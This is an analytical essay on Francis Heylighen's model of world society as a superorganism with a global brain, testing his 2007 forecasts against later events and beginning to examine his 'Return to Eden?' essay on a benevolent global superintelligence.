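# Francis Heylighen's Global Superorganism Model and His Essay "Return to Eden"

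## How Heylighen models society as a living organism

Francis Heylighen is a cyberneticist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. Cybernetics is the study of communication and control in complex systems such as animals, machines and institutions. On his university page, *Francis Heylighen*, he describes his main subject as the origin and evolution of complex organisation, especially intelligent organisation. Since the 1990s he has developed the idea that world society is becoming a superorganism, a living system made up of organisms, like an ant colony. In his model, the parts are people and their machines, and the internet serves as the nervous system. He calls the intelligence that people and their information technology form together the global brain. He set out the model at length in *The Global Superorganism* (2007), and in a 2015 essay, "Return to Eden?", he predicted that superhuman intelligence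 would arise across this network rather than in a single AI.

### An old comparison and its decline

The comparison of society with a body is at least as old as Aristotle. The British philosopher Herbert Spencer made it the basis of his *Principles of Sociology* (1876–96). According to Heylighen's *Conceptions of a Global Brain* (2011), Spencer held that a society, like an animal, becomes more complex as it grows, that its parts become more dependent on one another, and that it far outlives them. Spencer saw one fundamental difference: an animal concentrates feeling and thought in its brain, whereas in a society every member feels and thinks. In 1977 the computer scientist Valentin Turchin predicted that people would connect their nervous systems directly and merge into a global "superbeing". Turchin later founded the Principia Cybernetica Project, an online collaboration on cybernetics and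 evolution that Heylighen joined in 1990. In 1993 the biologist Gregory Stock presented the idea to a general audience under the name Metaman, and likened the spread of railways and communication lines to the growth of arteries and nerves.

Most sociologists had abandoned the comparison of society to an organism long before Stock wrote. Heylighen describes objections from both ends of the political spectrum. Marxists and others on the left complained that the comparison excused the existing order, as when the Roman consul Menenius Agrippa calmed rebellious plebeians by telling them that the whole body would die if the hands rose against the other organs. Defenders of laissez-faire economics thought it reduced individuals to little cells in a collective and so justified Hitler, Stalin and Mao. The older theories also pictured society as a fixed hierarchy with the government as its brain, which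 was a poor description of a fast-changing society.

Heylighen answered in 2007 that this criticism rests on an outdated picture of organisms. Biologists now describe a living body as many processes that keep adjusting to one another without central control. He also thought that most writers who had revived the comparison had only pointed out similarities. He wanted to identify the processes that make society behave like an organism and explain how evolution produces them.

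### Self-production and closure

Heylighen begins with a definition of life broad enough to include things without DNA. He uses the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's concept of autopoiesis, Greek for self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that keeps making its own parts. A cell qualifies because its chemical reactions constantly rebuild the molecules that take part in them. The definition does not require reproduction. Some crystals and computer viruses copy themselves without being alive, and Heylighen points out that nobody denies that a childless aunt is alive. Society may fit this definition because its production is circular. People raise other people with the help of tools, and make new tools with the help of old ones.

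Organisational closure is the stricter part of the idea. A living system is physically open, since it takes in matter and energy and gives off waste. Its organisation is closed because every part comes from other parts of the same system and nothing outside determines how they are arranged. A country is not closed in this way because it imports machines, people and know-how, and firms, cities and families are even less closed. Only world society is closed enough for Heylighen to call it alive, because it contains all the other social systems and has no other society to import from. He thinks this also explains why the theorists who applied autopoiesis to social systems could never agree on which ones had it.

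Maturana and Varela restricted the concept of autopoiesis to biological organisms. Their original definition required a system to produce its own boundary, as a cell produces its membrane, and world society does not do this. Heylighen replies that society does not need to, because the atmosphere shields it from cosmic rays and meteorites, and the crust shields it from the heat below. A hermit crab is still an organism even though it lives in a shell it found.

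The comparison with the crab is weaker than it seems, because the crab still has a skin of its own making inside the borrowed shell. A boundary should also separate a system from its surroundings, but air and rock enclose the wild forests and the oceans as well as society. Heylighen also replies that society's police, courts and armies serve as an immune system that distinguishes insiders from outsiders. But armies belong to countries, and his own list of the invaders they repel includes foreign enemies, which a world society would not have.

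Heylighen also loosens the definition of autopoiesis. Strictly, a system either has it or lacks it, but even an animal depends on organisation from outside, since it cannot live on air, water and minerals alone and must eat complex molecules that other organisms have built. Society similarly depends on trees for timber and on fuels that plants formed millions of years ago. Heylighen therefore proposes that a system is more autopoietic the more of its organisation it produces internally. This definition is more realistic, but it weakens his case for singling out the whole world, because a large, self-sufficient country also has a good deal of autopoiesis and world society differs only in having more.

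### Organs and their functions

For the anatomy of this organism Heylighen turns to the systems theorist James Grier Miller, whose *Living Systems* (1978) lists the functions that any living system must perform, from a cell to a society. Heylighen sorts them into two tables, one for the metabolism, which handles matter and energy, and one for the nervous system, which handles information. Four of the pairs give the flavour:

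| Function | In an animal | In society |
|---|---|---|
| Distributor (moves materials) | circulatory system | transport networks |
| Extruder (expels waste) | excretion, exhaling | sewers, waste disposal, smokestacks |
| Memory | neural memory | libraries, schools, collective knowledge |
| Decider (chooses actions) | higher brain functions | government, market, voters |

A function can be spread across a system rather than confined to one organ. The heart does little besides pump blood, but the immune system works all over the body. In society, the decider is also spread out, as the table suggests.

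In Miller's scheme, information flows in a line: it enters, the system processes it, and it leaves as a message. Heylighen makes the flow circular because he thinks an organism gathers information only to choose an action that will correct whatever has gone wrong. He therefore replaces Miller's two output functions, which encode and send messages, with an effector, which acts. In an animal, the effector consists of the nerves that drive the muscles, and in society it consists of ministers, managers, engineers and drivers.

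Miller's list gives Heylighen separate functions whose development he can follow one at a time. The tables cannot show that society is alive, since Miller also applied his list to bodily organs and local communities, which Heylighen does not count as organisms because they are not closed. Some entries also fit society loosely. Heylighen concedes that society as a whole has no real need of a skeleton, though bridges and buildings provide physical support locally.

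### The market as a controller with nobody in charge

The control loop in Heylighen's model comes from William Powers, the founder of perceptual control theory. In Powers's loop, an organism has a preferred state, called the reference level. It perceives its actual state, acts to reduce the difference, perceives the result and acts again. This process is called negative feedback. Warm-blooded animals use it to keep their temperature steady by sweating or shivering. Powers adds that the loop must amplify, so that a small deviation sets off a comparatively large correction. Otherwise, the outcome will depend as much on the disturbance as on the goal.

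Heylighen's main social example is the market. Demand is the reference level, and supply is the state that the system perceives. When a good runs short, its price rises, which leads producers to make more of it. Supply then recovers and the price falls back. Heylighen calls this distributed control because the regulation results from all the buyers and sellers acting on one another, with nobody directing it.

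In *Selection of Organization at the Social Level* (1995), Heylighen and the social scientist Donald Campbell had argued that negative feedback alone does not make the market a control system in Powers's sense. They wrote that market feedback tends to be smaller than the fluctuation that caused it and has no fixed norm to return to. Powers himself denied that any control system exists above the level of the individual. Two years later, in *The Economy as a Distributed, Learning Control System*, Heylighen redefined demand and concluded that the market was a control system after all. He changed the term's meaning from what consumers want beyond what is already available to everything they are willing and able to buy, a quantity that could enter the loop from outside as a goal. He acknowledged that under this definition a person with no money creates no demand, so the loop does not respond to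 that person's needs. He left it to governments to adjust demand through taxes and subsidies.

The 1997 model has two equations. In the first, producers' effort equals K times the gap between demand and supply, where K measures how strongly the economy reacts. In the second, supply equals E times the difference between effort and the scarcity of resources, where E measures how far outside conditions move supply. Heylighen contrasts a poor Ethiopian farming community, where K is low and the crops' water depends largely on rain, with California, where K is high and producers can pump in more water from far away as soon as farmers need it.

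Heylighen's condition for good control, that K be much larger than E, is not quite right. Solving the two equations gives a gap between demand and supply of (demand + E × scarcity) / (1 + K × E), so closing the gap requires a large product of K and E. If K is 1 and E is 0.01, K is a hundred times E, but about 99 per cent of demand goes unmet even when resources are not scarce.

A worked example, which is an illustration and not Heylighen's own, makes the effect of amplification easier to see. Write G for the gain, the product of K and E, and d for the disturbance: the error that a bad harvest would cause if nobody reacted. Producers answer each unit of remaining error with G units of correction. The remaining error e is then d − G × e, which works out as

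e = d / (1 + G)

A shortfall of 10 units shrinks to 5 when the gain, G, is 1, and to 1 when G is 9. By this arithmetic, more gain always means better control. Heylighen makes the same claim for modern economies. He uses "friction" to mean whatever slows the movement of goods, people, money or information. He argues that as friction falls, smaller errors trigger quicker and stronger corrections, and the market stays closer to balance.

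### What happens when producers react late

The formula contains no time. It assumes that the extra supply arrives at the very moment of the shortage, and Heylighen's equations of 1997 assume the same. Farmers cannot work like that. The encyclopedia article *Cobweb Cycles* puts the lag between decision and supply at one season for corn, a few seasons for livestock and some years for fruit trees. Suppose, then, that producers respond to the error of the period before:

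e(next) = d − G × e(now)

In this example, a shortage counts as negative, the gain G is 1.5, and the market starts in balance but faces the same disturbance of −10 in every period. The error runs 0, −10, 5, −17.5, 16.25, and its swings keep growing. Producers respond to the shortage of 10 by bringing 15 extra units to market, which creates a glut of 5. They then make 7.5 units less than normal, and the shortage returns at 17.5. With the same gain and no delay, the market would have settled at a shortage of 4.

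In this example, the swings die out if the gain is below 1, repeat forever if it is exactly 1, and grow if it is above 1. But a gain below 1 leaves more than half of the disturbance uncorrected, since d / (1 + G) is then larger than half of d. A market with this simple lag therefore cannot both settle down and correct most of a disturbance. The weak feedback that Heylighen and Campbell criticized in markets in 1995 is what keeps the swings in such a market from growing.

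Economists call such swings cobweb cycles, and writers on agriculture described them as early as the 1820s. Poitras, in *Cobweb Theory, Market Stability and Price Expectations*, quotes Ezekiel's 1938 conclusion that even pure competition provides no "automatic self-regulating mechanism" to ensure the full use of resources. Real producers, though, can look further back than last season's price. Dufresne and Vázquez-Abad, in *Cobweb Theorems with Production Lags and Price Forecasting*, found that prices are steadier when forecasts are based on a longer period. They also found that longer production lags do not necessarily make prices unstable, although very long ones lead to cycles of constant size.

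So Heylighen's claim holds where faster reaction removes the delay, as it may on a computerised stock exchange. Where the delay remains, stronger reaction can do harm. An apple tree takes just as long to bear fruit even if better communication lets the grower learn of a shortage sooner. Heylighen attributes instability to positive feedback, in which a change triggers more change in the same direction, as when buyers chase a rising share price. But the delayed market above is also unstable, although it contains only negative feedback.

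### From specialists to a higher level of control

In Heylighen's account, a crowd of individuals begins to acquire such loops when its members specialise. Someone who lives near fruit trees finds it easier to trade fruit for meat than to join the hunt. That person picks more fruit, gets better at it and receives more requests for it, which encourages further specialisation. But a full-time fruit picker has to rely on other people for other needs. This makes dependable cooperation more valuable, and such cooperation makes it safer to specialise. Heylighen argues that specialisation and cooperation reinforce each other at an increasing pace until similar units become an organised whole with a new level of control above them. Turchin calls this step a metasystem transition. Single cells went through it when they formed multicellular bodies, and Heylighen sees globalisation as the same process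 on a planetary scale.

In their joint paper, Heylighen and Campbell stress how hard this step is. Cooperation invites free riders, who benefit without contributing and so do better than those who contribute. Ants have nearly eliminated the problem because their workers are sterile and can pass on their genes only by helping the queen. Humans have their own children and keep competing within every group they form. Heylighen and Campbell cite a count by the biologist Leo Buss to show how rarely evolution completes this step. Of 23 groups of protists, mostly single-celled organisms, 17 have produced multicellular forms, but only the plants, fungi and animals developed specialised cells in more than a handful of species. People do restrain one another through means such as law, religion, markets and the watchfulness of neighbours, but Heylighen and Campbell judged these to be imperfect and often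 at odds with each other.

Their most serious doubt concerns the world as a whole. Selection can build well-integrated ant nests because nests compete and the badly organised ones die out. World society has no competitors, so no such process can improve it. This is in tension with the 2007 model, which counts world society as closed precisely because there is no other society outside it. The lack of other societies qualifies it as a living system but also removes the process that usually gives living systems their organisation.

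In 2007, Heylighen argued that a society can become more efficient without selection from outside because its parts adapt to one another. Every supplier adapts to its customers and to its own suppliers, and the inefficient ones lose business, so the whole network becomes more efficient and more coherent. This is plausible for supply chains but does not hold in general, as an example in the 1995 paper shows. Each tree in a forest grows taller so that its neighbours will not shade it. The trees all end up with about as much light as before, but with trunks that take more resources to grow and a greater risk of falling in a storm. When mutual adaptation leaves every part worse off in this way, something has to restrain the parts.

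Heylighen has changed his position more than once on whether society really is an organism. In 1995 he and Campbell disagreed outright with Turchin, because the word "superorganism" implied much stronger integration than they could find. On the Principia Cybernetica Web page *The Social Superorganism and its Global Brain*, last revised in 2000, he compared humanity with slime moulds and sponges, whose cells can live alone or together, but added that the superorganism "seems to turn from a metaphor into a reality". In the 2007 paper he argues that world society is autopoietic and therefore alive in an abstract sense, but also that whether it is a superorganism in the strict sense matters less than how far it is useful to model it as one. In 2011 he wrote that evolutionary biology's answer was "not yet", and objected only that biologists overlook shared knowledge and communication technology.

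The claim that the organism model is useful is easier to defend than the claim that society is literally alive, because the first requires only that the model produce results. The literal claim relies on a borrowed boundary and on a closure that comes in degrees. Heylighen asks whether the organism model is necessary, since a simpler theory of social evolution would predict most of the same trends. He answers that only the organism model draws attention to particular functions, such as an immune system or a distributor, and so yields a specific forecast for each.

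## The 2007 forecasts and what became of them

Heylighen's forecasts from the organism model can be checked because he gave them deadlines. At the end of the 2007 paper, he tentatively predicted that most of the developments he described would take place within 10 to 20 years, or between 2017 and 2027. He expected the superorganism itself to be plain to everyone within half a century. He wrote that one failed prediction would be a reason to think harder about how society works, but several would be "sufficient ground to abandon the model".

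These deadlines are older than the published paper. An undated manuscript that Heylighen had submitted to a different journal gives them in the same words. An online library dates the manuscript to 2002, and Principia Cybernetica Web's *References on the Global Brain / Superorganism*, a reading list he last changed in April 2003, already names the paper. Before publication he updated some of the examples but not the deadlines. For instance, he dropped the fax machine from a list of communication media and replaced a remark about the creation of a common European currency with one about countries that refused to join it. Counted from 2002, the 20 years ran out in 2022.

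### What falling friction does

Most of the forecasts depend on falling friction, meaning that technology makes it easier to move goods, people, money and information. Heylighen compares the result to ice, on which a skater goes faster than a runner but has more trouble stopping. Cheap travel helps both tourists and infectious diseases, and fast networks carry messages and computer viruses. He finds the same trade-off in the body, where the circulatory system gave microbes as well as nutrients a quick route to every organ, and white blood cells evolved to deal with the microbes. He expects society to respond similarly, with transnational agencies to fight crime and common rules for bank transfers.

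Falling friction also lengthens chains of cause and effect. In a row of billiard balls, each ball hits the next a little more weakly, and the chain ends sooner on a rough table. In a hypothetical chain where each event passes on half of its force, the seventh effect has less than 1 per cent of the original force. If each event passes on nine tenths, the force takes 44 steps to fall that low. A firm or government therefore has to watch many more distant events, and may miss the important ones or receive more reports than it can handle. Heylighen concludes that society will need, and will develop, a stronger nervous system.

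The need is real, but that does not mean the remedy will develop. White blood cells evolved through competition between animals, and world society has no competitors.

### Delivery tunnels under cities

Heylighen's most concrete forecast concerns the distributor, the function performed by an animal's circulatory system. In 2007, online shopping still required someone to load a truck and drive it to the customer's door. He proposed a network of tunnels connecting all homes and warehouses in dense cities. Robots would fill containers, conveyor belts would carry them to the customer's basement, and waste would leave the house the same way. He thought the network would be no more difficult or costly to build than roads or sewers, and noted that the Dutch were already testing prototypes.

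No city has built one. The best-known project of this kind, Switzerland's Cargo Sous Terrain, would carry freight only between hubs, not to people's basements. According to Swissinfo's *Future freight*, its promoters first proposed it in 2013 and later insisted that the first tunnels, between Härkingen and Zurich, would be ready by 2031. The backers, who included the country's largest retailers and its post office, promised to cut heavy lorry traffic on motorways by up to 40 per cent, according to Le News' *Work on Switzerland's underground dream halted* (2025). In September 2025 the federal government, the cantons on the route and the city of Zurich suspended their planning work. Swiss law requires private investors to pay for the whole project, and an outside investigation confirmed that the company had not secured the money, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland halts work on futuristic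 underground freight transport facility*.

Transport Journal reports that independent experts had found in the same year that the project could be technically feasible and economically sensible. The company now wants to start with city deliveries above ground and add tunnels later. *The freight-only underground transport system "Cargo Sous Terrain (CST)" project*, a presentation on the website of Japan's transport ministry (MLIT), describes a problem with the original design, which used self-driving vehicles with room for two pallets each. Pallets arrive at the surface irregularly, so half-empty vehicles would have had to wait in the tunnel, holding up the rest. By March 2026 the company favoured a cable-hauled system in a narrower tunnel, but it was still answering the government's comments and had not begun construction.

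Japan is planning automated freight roads between Tokyo and Osaka, either on the central strips of expressways or underneath the expressways. According to the Japan Times (2025), the target date is the mid-2030s, and the roads are expected to cover 8 to 22 per cent of a forecast shortage in transport capacity. The transport ministry (MLIT) scheduled trials at a test track and at Narita airport for October to December 2026, before an experiment on an unfinished expressway by fiscal 2027. Even if the plan succeeds, the roads will come late and will connect cities, and vans will still make the final deliveries.

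Heylighen may have misjudged the cost of the network because he compared it to blood vessels. An embryo grows its vessels together with its tissues, but a city has to dig under streets already full of pipes, and somebody has to pay for most of the network before it carries any parcels.

### An immune system for computers

Heylighen took the idea of a computer immune system from a 1998 paper by the computer scientists Anil Somayaji, Steven Hofmeyr and Stephanie Forrest. Just as white blood cells distinguish the body's own cells from intruders, a program could learn how a computer normally behaves and react when something departs from that pattern, even if the virus is new.

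Much of this now exists. Commercial security programs learn the normal behaviour of a company's machines and cut off those that deviate from it, and a new attack on one customer can improve protection for the others within hours. Automatic repair has also begun. In August 2025, at the final of a competition run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, AI systems found 54 planted flaws in widely used software and patched 43 of them without human help.

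The forecast of an immune system for the network has come partly true. Many competing security products protect those who buy them, but the network as a whole still has no immune system, and the products can fail. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which is closer to an autoimmune disease than to an infection. In 2025 an attack stopped production at the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for weeks.

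### A web that learns from its readers

The learning web was the forecast closest to Heylighen's own research. Authors link web pages by hand, and each knows only a fraction of the relevant pages. From 1996 Heylighen and his colleague Johan Bollen worked on ways to let readers create the links instead. They borrowed the psychologist Donald Hebb's rule that nerve cells form a stronger connection when they become active shortly after one another. In their web version, the link from page A to page B becomes stronger each time someone reads B soon after A, and links that few people use fade. Pages that were far apart can gain a direct link if enough readers find their way from one to the other.

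Heylighen then needed a way to use these links to answer questions, and he called this "thinking". The method, spreading activation, also comes from models of the brain. A program gives some activation to the concepts that describe a problem. The activation flows along the links in proportion to their strength, and each neighbouring concept adds up what it receives:

activation received = sum of (activation of each starting concept × strength of its link)

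When Heylighen and Bollen gave their prototype the words "building", "work" and "paper", it returned "office". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each word starts with an activation of 1 and their links to "office" have strengths of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, so "office" receives 1.5. "House" might receive 0.9 from "building" and 0.1 from "work", and "book" might receive 0.8 from "paper" and 0.2 from "work", for a total of 1 each. "Office" ranks first, although "building" alone would have led to "house" and "paper" alone to "book". A keyword search could not do this because it finds only pages that contain the words the user typed.

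Recommender systems now do the learning half of this on an enormous scale. Heylighen described the basic technique in 2007, in which a system records many people's preferences and suggests to each person what others with similar tastes have liked. *Scientific Publications Francis Heylighen* lists a 2002 paper he wrote with Bollen that applied Hebb's rule to recommendations in a digital library. Video sites, shops and music services have since built their businesses on the same principle, but they keep what they learn in private databases, and authors still create most of the links on the open web.

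Another drawback of learning from use is positive feedback. A strong link brings a page more readers, and their visits strengthen the link further, even if a better page exists. Elsewhere in the paper, Heylighen uses positive feedback to explain how one technical standard drives out others of similar value. A web that learned only by his rule would be prone to the same lock-in.

Language models come closer to the "thinking" half. They too respond to a cluster of cues without needing an exact keyword, so any current chatbot can infer "office" from "building", "work" and "paper". But they learn differently. Hebb's rule strengthens a connection whenever two things occur together, while a language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text and adjusts its connections to reduce its errors. It learns mainly from what people have written, not from the order in which they read it. Heylighen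 had explored a similar idea in a 2001 paper on networks that learn associations from words occurring together in texts.

Heylighen was right that association would get further than the logical deduction of older AI programs. In 2007 he also hoped that authors would label their pages according to a formal scheme of concepts, so that a computer could work out that advice about dogs applies to a poodle. Language models learned such facts from ordinary text, without the labels. He wrongly predicted that the web's intelligence would not require sophisticated AI programs, because he thought it was enough to help the information on the network organise itself. It took very large neural networks, which a few companies trained at great expense.

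These models may weaken the mechanism he had in mind, which depends on people moving from page to page. The Pew Research Center studied the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on a search result in 8 per cent of visits when Google showed an AI summary, against 15 per cent when it did not. People now have the associative machine that Heylighen forecast, but it is a set of models trained largely on the web rather than the web itself.

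### Control of the economy

Heylighen expected falling friction to improve control of the economy in the long run, because markets would correct smaller errors more quickly. He suggested that this might already explain the low inflation and surprisingly stable growth of the "new economy". The paper appeared in March 2007, and the financial crisis began that summer. World output shrank in 2009 for the first time since the Second World War, and it shrank by more in 2020. Inflation in the United States reached 9.1 per cent in June 2022 and was 3 per cent in September 2025, still above the central bank's 2 per cent target.

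Heylighen's account of the mechanism was more accurate than his forecast. He had warned that easy movement of money makes booms and busts more dangerous and that frequent travel spreads disease faster, and these two dangers lay behind the two contractions. But he wrongly assumed that quicker correction would outweigh the new instability. Where production takes time, a stronger reaction can make a market swing more widely. The subtitle of a paper he submitted in 2005, "why increasing efficiency leads to decreasing control", suggests that he also had doubts.

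Control did not visibly improve over the period Heylighen chose. A defender could reply that the forecast was about the long term and that crises lead to better regulation, and governments did make banks hold more capital after 2008. But if stability confirms the forecast and every crisis counts as a step towards stability, no record could refute it.

### Freedom and the fear of a totalitarian organism

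The old objection that comparing society to an organism excuses dictatorship was raised again over Heylighen's global brain. In his reading list for Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen complained that a *New Scientist* article of June 2000 had overemphasized the "Big Brother" side of the global brain and played down its built-in protections. A second fear was that people would become like the Borg, the part-machine beings in *Star Trek* who think and act as one. Heylighen had answered both fears in March 2000 in *The superorganism*, on Principia Cybernetica Web, and he expanded the answer in 2007.

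His argument starts from British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, under which a controller needs at least as many different responses as there are different situations that call for one. If a hospital has ten departments and each may face any of four problems on a given day, the hospital can be in 4¹⁰ states, or more than a million. A director who made every decision would need a response to each combination, whereas a department that handles its own problems needs only four. Heylighen concludes that a complex system should leave decisions to its parts wherever it can.

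According to the systems theorist Arvid Aulin's law of requisite hierarchy, the better the parts of a system can control their own affairs, the fewer levels of supervision they need. Hierarchies should therefore flatten as technology makes people and firms more capable. Heylighen's own example is also a hospital. Once communication is cheap, the hospital can hand its cleaning to an outside firm that serves many hospitals and is subordinate to none of them. The hospital specifies which rooms should be clean, and the firm decides how to clean them.

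From this he argues that a Borg-like society would be inefficient, because a global organism copes best when its members think for themselves and try different strategies. Even an ant colony finds more food if some ants stray from the trail. A Soviet-style dictatorship fails because its planners get little feedback on the results of their commands. Soviet planners, for example, could not work out how many shoes people needed. He also argues that global integration makes organisations depend on one another, which makes it harder for any of them to dominate. He therefore predicted more freedom, democracy and decentralisation.

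Ashby's law does not support so strong a claim. It requires the controller's variety to match the system's, but delegation is not the only way to achieve this. A government can reduce its citizens' variety by censoring them and punishing those who deviate. It can also increase its own variety, which computers have made much easier. A secret police force that relied on paper files could follow only a limited number of people, while software can scan the messages of a whole population. The law also gives rulers no motive to delegate, and a dictator may accept a less efficient country in order to keep control of it.

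Another weakness of the hospital example is that the cleaners gain a say in how they work but not in what the work is for. Heylighen calls this functional autonomy, and it is much less than political freedom. Companies can use cheap communication to take away even this autonomy, as when a delivery app chooses a driver's route and times each stop.

The evidence on hierarchies is mixed for similar reasons. Large firms have removed layers of management, and Amazon told its divisions to have at least 15 per cent more staff per manager by early 2025. But Julie Wulf, in *The Flattened Firm* (2012), found that flattening in large American companies often gave the people at the top more control. This is consistent with the theory Heylighen relies on, that firms exist because dealing on the market is costly. Ronald Coase, who proposed it in 1937, pointed out that inventions such as the telephone also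 make it cheaper to manage a large firm.

The record on political freedom is worse. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, reported in *Freedom in the World 2025* that global freedom had declined in 2024 for the nineteenth year in a row, with 60 countries becoming less free and 34 becoming freer. The decline began in 2006, the year before Heylighen published his forecast. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies in its *Democracy Report 2025*, the first time in more than two decades that autocracies were in the majority. It estimated that 72 per cent of the world's people lived in autocracies.

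Interdependence did not keep any one organisation from dominating the network either. In August 2024 a US federal court ruled that Google, which handled nearly 90 per cent of the country's search queries, had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025 the court ordered it to share some of its search data with competitors, partly because the data from so many users helps Google stay ahead. Heylighen had allowed for global monopolies in some industries, such as operating systems, but he expected outsourcing and new specialist firms to make up for the lost diversity.

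Some of the freedoms Heylighen had in mind have grown. Far more people can publish their views, study online or work for a foreign employer than in 2007, and the internet has reached poorer countries, as he predicted. He treated this kind of choice and political liberty as parts of a single trend, but since 2007 such choices have continued to spread while political liberty has declined, often in countries where nearly everyone is online.

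### Rival blocs

Heylighen thought the world was unlikely to divide into "separate, competing superorganisms". A country that leaves the global system loses access to goods and technology, as North Korea has. If a whole bloc leaves together, small differences in growth will widen until the slower bloc opens up to learn from the faster one, as happened at the end of the Cold War. Fast communication also pushes everyone towards the same technical standards, and he believed people everywhere already share the same basic values.

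The rivalry between the United States and China does not fit this account well. China opened its economy and caught up in many industries, but it kept its political system and heavily filters its internet. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China. In April 2025 it raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145 per cent, and China restricted exports of rare-earth metals, which many industries need. Each country used the other's dependence as leverage, which gave both governments a reason to rely less on each other.

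Even so, the two sides have not separated. They cut the highest tariffs within weeks, and both still trade with most of the world. Heylighen predicted only that a split would not last, and it is too early to say he was wrong. A lasting split would supply the competition between societies that Heylighen and Campbell had found missing, but it would be awkward for the model because world society would no longer be the single closed system that Heylighen calls alive.

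### Did the forecasts need an organism?

Heylighen concedes that a simpler theory would predict most of the same trends, and this applies to economic control, flatter hierarchies, personal freedom and the absence of blocs. Many writers of the 1990s expected all four without thinking of society as alive. The three remaining forecasts, which he credited to the organism model alone, are the computer immune system, the automatic distribution network and the web that learns.

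But people were already working on all three ideas when Heylighen wrote. The Dutch were testing tunnels, Somayaji and his colleagues had described the computer immune system, and Heylighen and Bollen had built a learning web. The last two ideas come from the immune system and brain of an individual animal, so an engineer can copy either without believing that society is an organism. The model gave Heylighen a reason to group these projects together and expect them to succeed, but it did not predict them.

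His refutation rule is hard to apply because he did not specify how many failures count as "several" or how to measure things like control of the economy. He also warned that the time scale is usually the least reliable part of a forecast. Still, three of the seven forecasts clearly failed: the tunnels do not exist, the economy did not become visibly easier to control, and political freedom has declined. Three is "several" in the ordinary sense, so by his own rule these failures are grounds for abandoning the model, at least in its 2007 form.

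Of the three failed forecasts, only the one about tunnels was specific to the organism model. The other two relied on the assumption that lower friction brings better control and more freedom, so they count equally against any theory of globalisation that makes the same assumption. Someone could drop that assumption and keep Miller's list of functions as a guide to what a society needs, but the list alone would not show where society is heading. Heylighen kept the larger idea. In September 2021, in *Glimpsing the Global Brain*, he and the evolutionary biologist Wilson were still discussing whether humans might become the neurons of a planetary brain.

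## "Return to Eden": four promised powers and four dangers

In the 2007 paper, the global brain makes markets steadier, deliveries quicker and people freer. In "Return to Eden?" Heylighen expects it to solve all individual and social problems within a few decades. He drafted the essay in 2013 with a subtitle that ended in "an Omnipotent Global Intelligence", as P2P Foundation Wiki's *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence* records, and later changed those words to "a Global Superintelligence". It became chapter ten of Ben and Ted Goertzel's *The End of the Beginning* (2015), a collection about life on the brink of the Singularity, a hypothetical runaway growth of intelligence to far above the human level. Ben Goertzel is an AI researcher and Ted Goertzel a sociologist, and their other contributors wrote about longer lives, the future of money and a possible war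 over intelligent machines. CLEA's *Global brain and the future information society*, a page of Heylighen's research centre, dates the chapter to 2014, but he announced the book only in August 2015, in a message headed *Book "The End of the Beginning" finally published!*

Heylighen had already defended utopias in *The Global Brain as a New Utopia* (2002). He wrote that life expectancy, wealth and education were improving, but that rapid change left people anxious and they needed a positive picture of the future to work towards. He thought earlier utopias had failed because their inventors ignored the complexity of society and the contradictions in human nature. A new one would have to be realistic and simple enough to picture, and he admitted that these requirements conflict.

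Heylighen uses the Garden of Eden to mean the abundance and peace that supposedly existed before civilisation. According to the abstract on the P2P Foundation Wiki, the global brain in his Eden would support and challenge people to develop their abilities as far as possible, and they would go on creating new knowledge. A picture like this can motivate people even if it is inaccurate. But Heylighen also presents it as a forecast based on present trends, technologies and the mechanisms of evolution, so it needs evidence.

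### Knowing everything, being everywhere, making anything

Heylighen describes the global brain's future abilities with four words that theologians apply to God, but gives each a practical meaning. Omniscience means knowing everything needed to solve our problems. Omnipresence means being available anywhere at any time. Omnipotence means being able to provide any product or service at negligible cost, and omnibenevolence means aiming at the greatest happiness for the greatest number. Cadell Last, another writer on the global brain, listed the technologies behind each power in a 2014 HuffPost summary.

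For omniscience, Last cites AI, free online university courses and the semantic web, the scheme of labelled pages that Heylighen had hoped for in 2007. Everyone would have a lifelong assistant that tracks what they know and what they still need to learn, and that might identify their goals better than they can. Chatbots already provide much of the teaching. But people have reasons to hide some of the knowledge needed to solve problems. However good the network is, a seller does not reveal the lowest price he would accept, and a general does not publish his plans.

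Omnipresence depends on wearable computers, cloud computing and the "internet of things", meaning everyday objects with sensors and a network connection. In his 2002 essay, Heylighen described an early example, a website that the Brussels public transport company had run since the spring of 2001 to work out the quickest combination of tram, bus, underground and walking. He proposed adding wireless access, satellite positioning, automatic payment and private drivers who would take passengers for a fee. Smartphones now offer all of this, so he extrapolated well here. Last also wants the network to detect a fire or a murder at once and respond. A network that could detect every murder would need sensors in every home, and whoever had access to them could watch everyone.

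Last's case for omnipotence relies on robots, 3D printers and nano-assemblers, which are hypothetical machines that would build objects from tiny components. He expects them to do for food, houses and vehicles what digital technology did for books and music. The comparison works for designs, which people can copy almost for free, but a house also needs land, materials and energy. If labour made up 40 per cent of the price of a house and robots did all of it for free, the buyer would still pay the other 60 per cent. The price would become negligible only if land, materials and energy also became nearly free, and 3D printing cannot increase the supply of land in a city.

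### Would the global brain be benevolent?

The first three attributes are abilities, and a dictator could use all of them. Only the fourth makes the global brain's future an Eden, and Last calls it the hardest to justify with mechanisms. He relies instead on correlations: as people become better educated, richer and more familiar with other cultures, they become less violent. From this he concludes that the global brain should end murder, war, slavery and dictatorship. But the causation may run the other way, since peace also makes it easier to educate people and get rich. In a later passage on organism.earth, Heylighen compares the global brain's powers with the classic attributes of God and mentions only the first three, perhaps for brevity.

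Heylighen argued more fully for benevolence in the 2007 paper, where he predicted a worldwide consensus on values. He acknowledged that countries disagree about whether the death penalty is barbaric or just, and that one religion forbids pork and another beef, but he argued that people agree on more basic values. In his view, all ethical systems condemn murder, theft, rape and lying, and people everywhere value health, wealth, friendship, knowledge, safety, equality and freedom. He proposed checking this list by finding out which social and economic conditions go with greater happiness across different groups of people, and by working out which conditions help individuals and societies to survive. He found the resulting list "remarkably similar" to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and took this as evidence that people can agree on universal standards by reasoning. How to apply them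 remains open to discussion, which he expected the global network to speed up.

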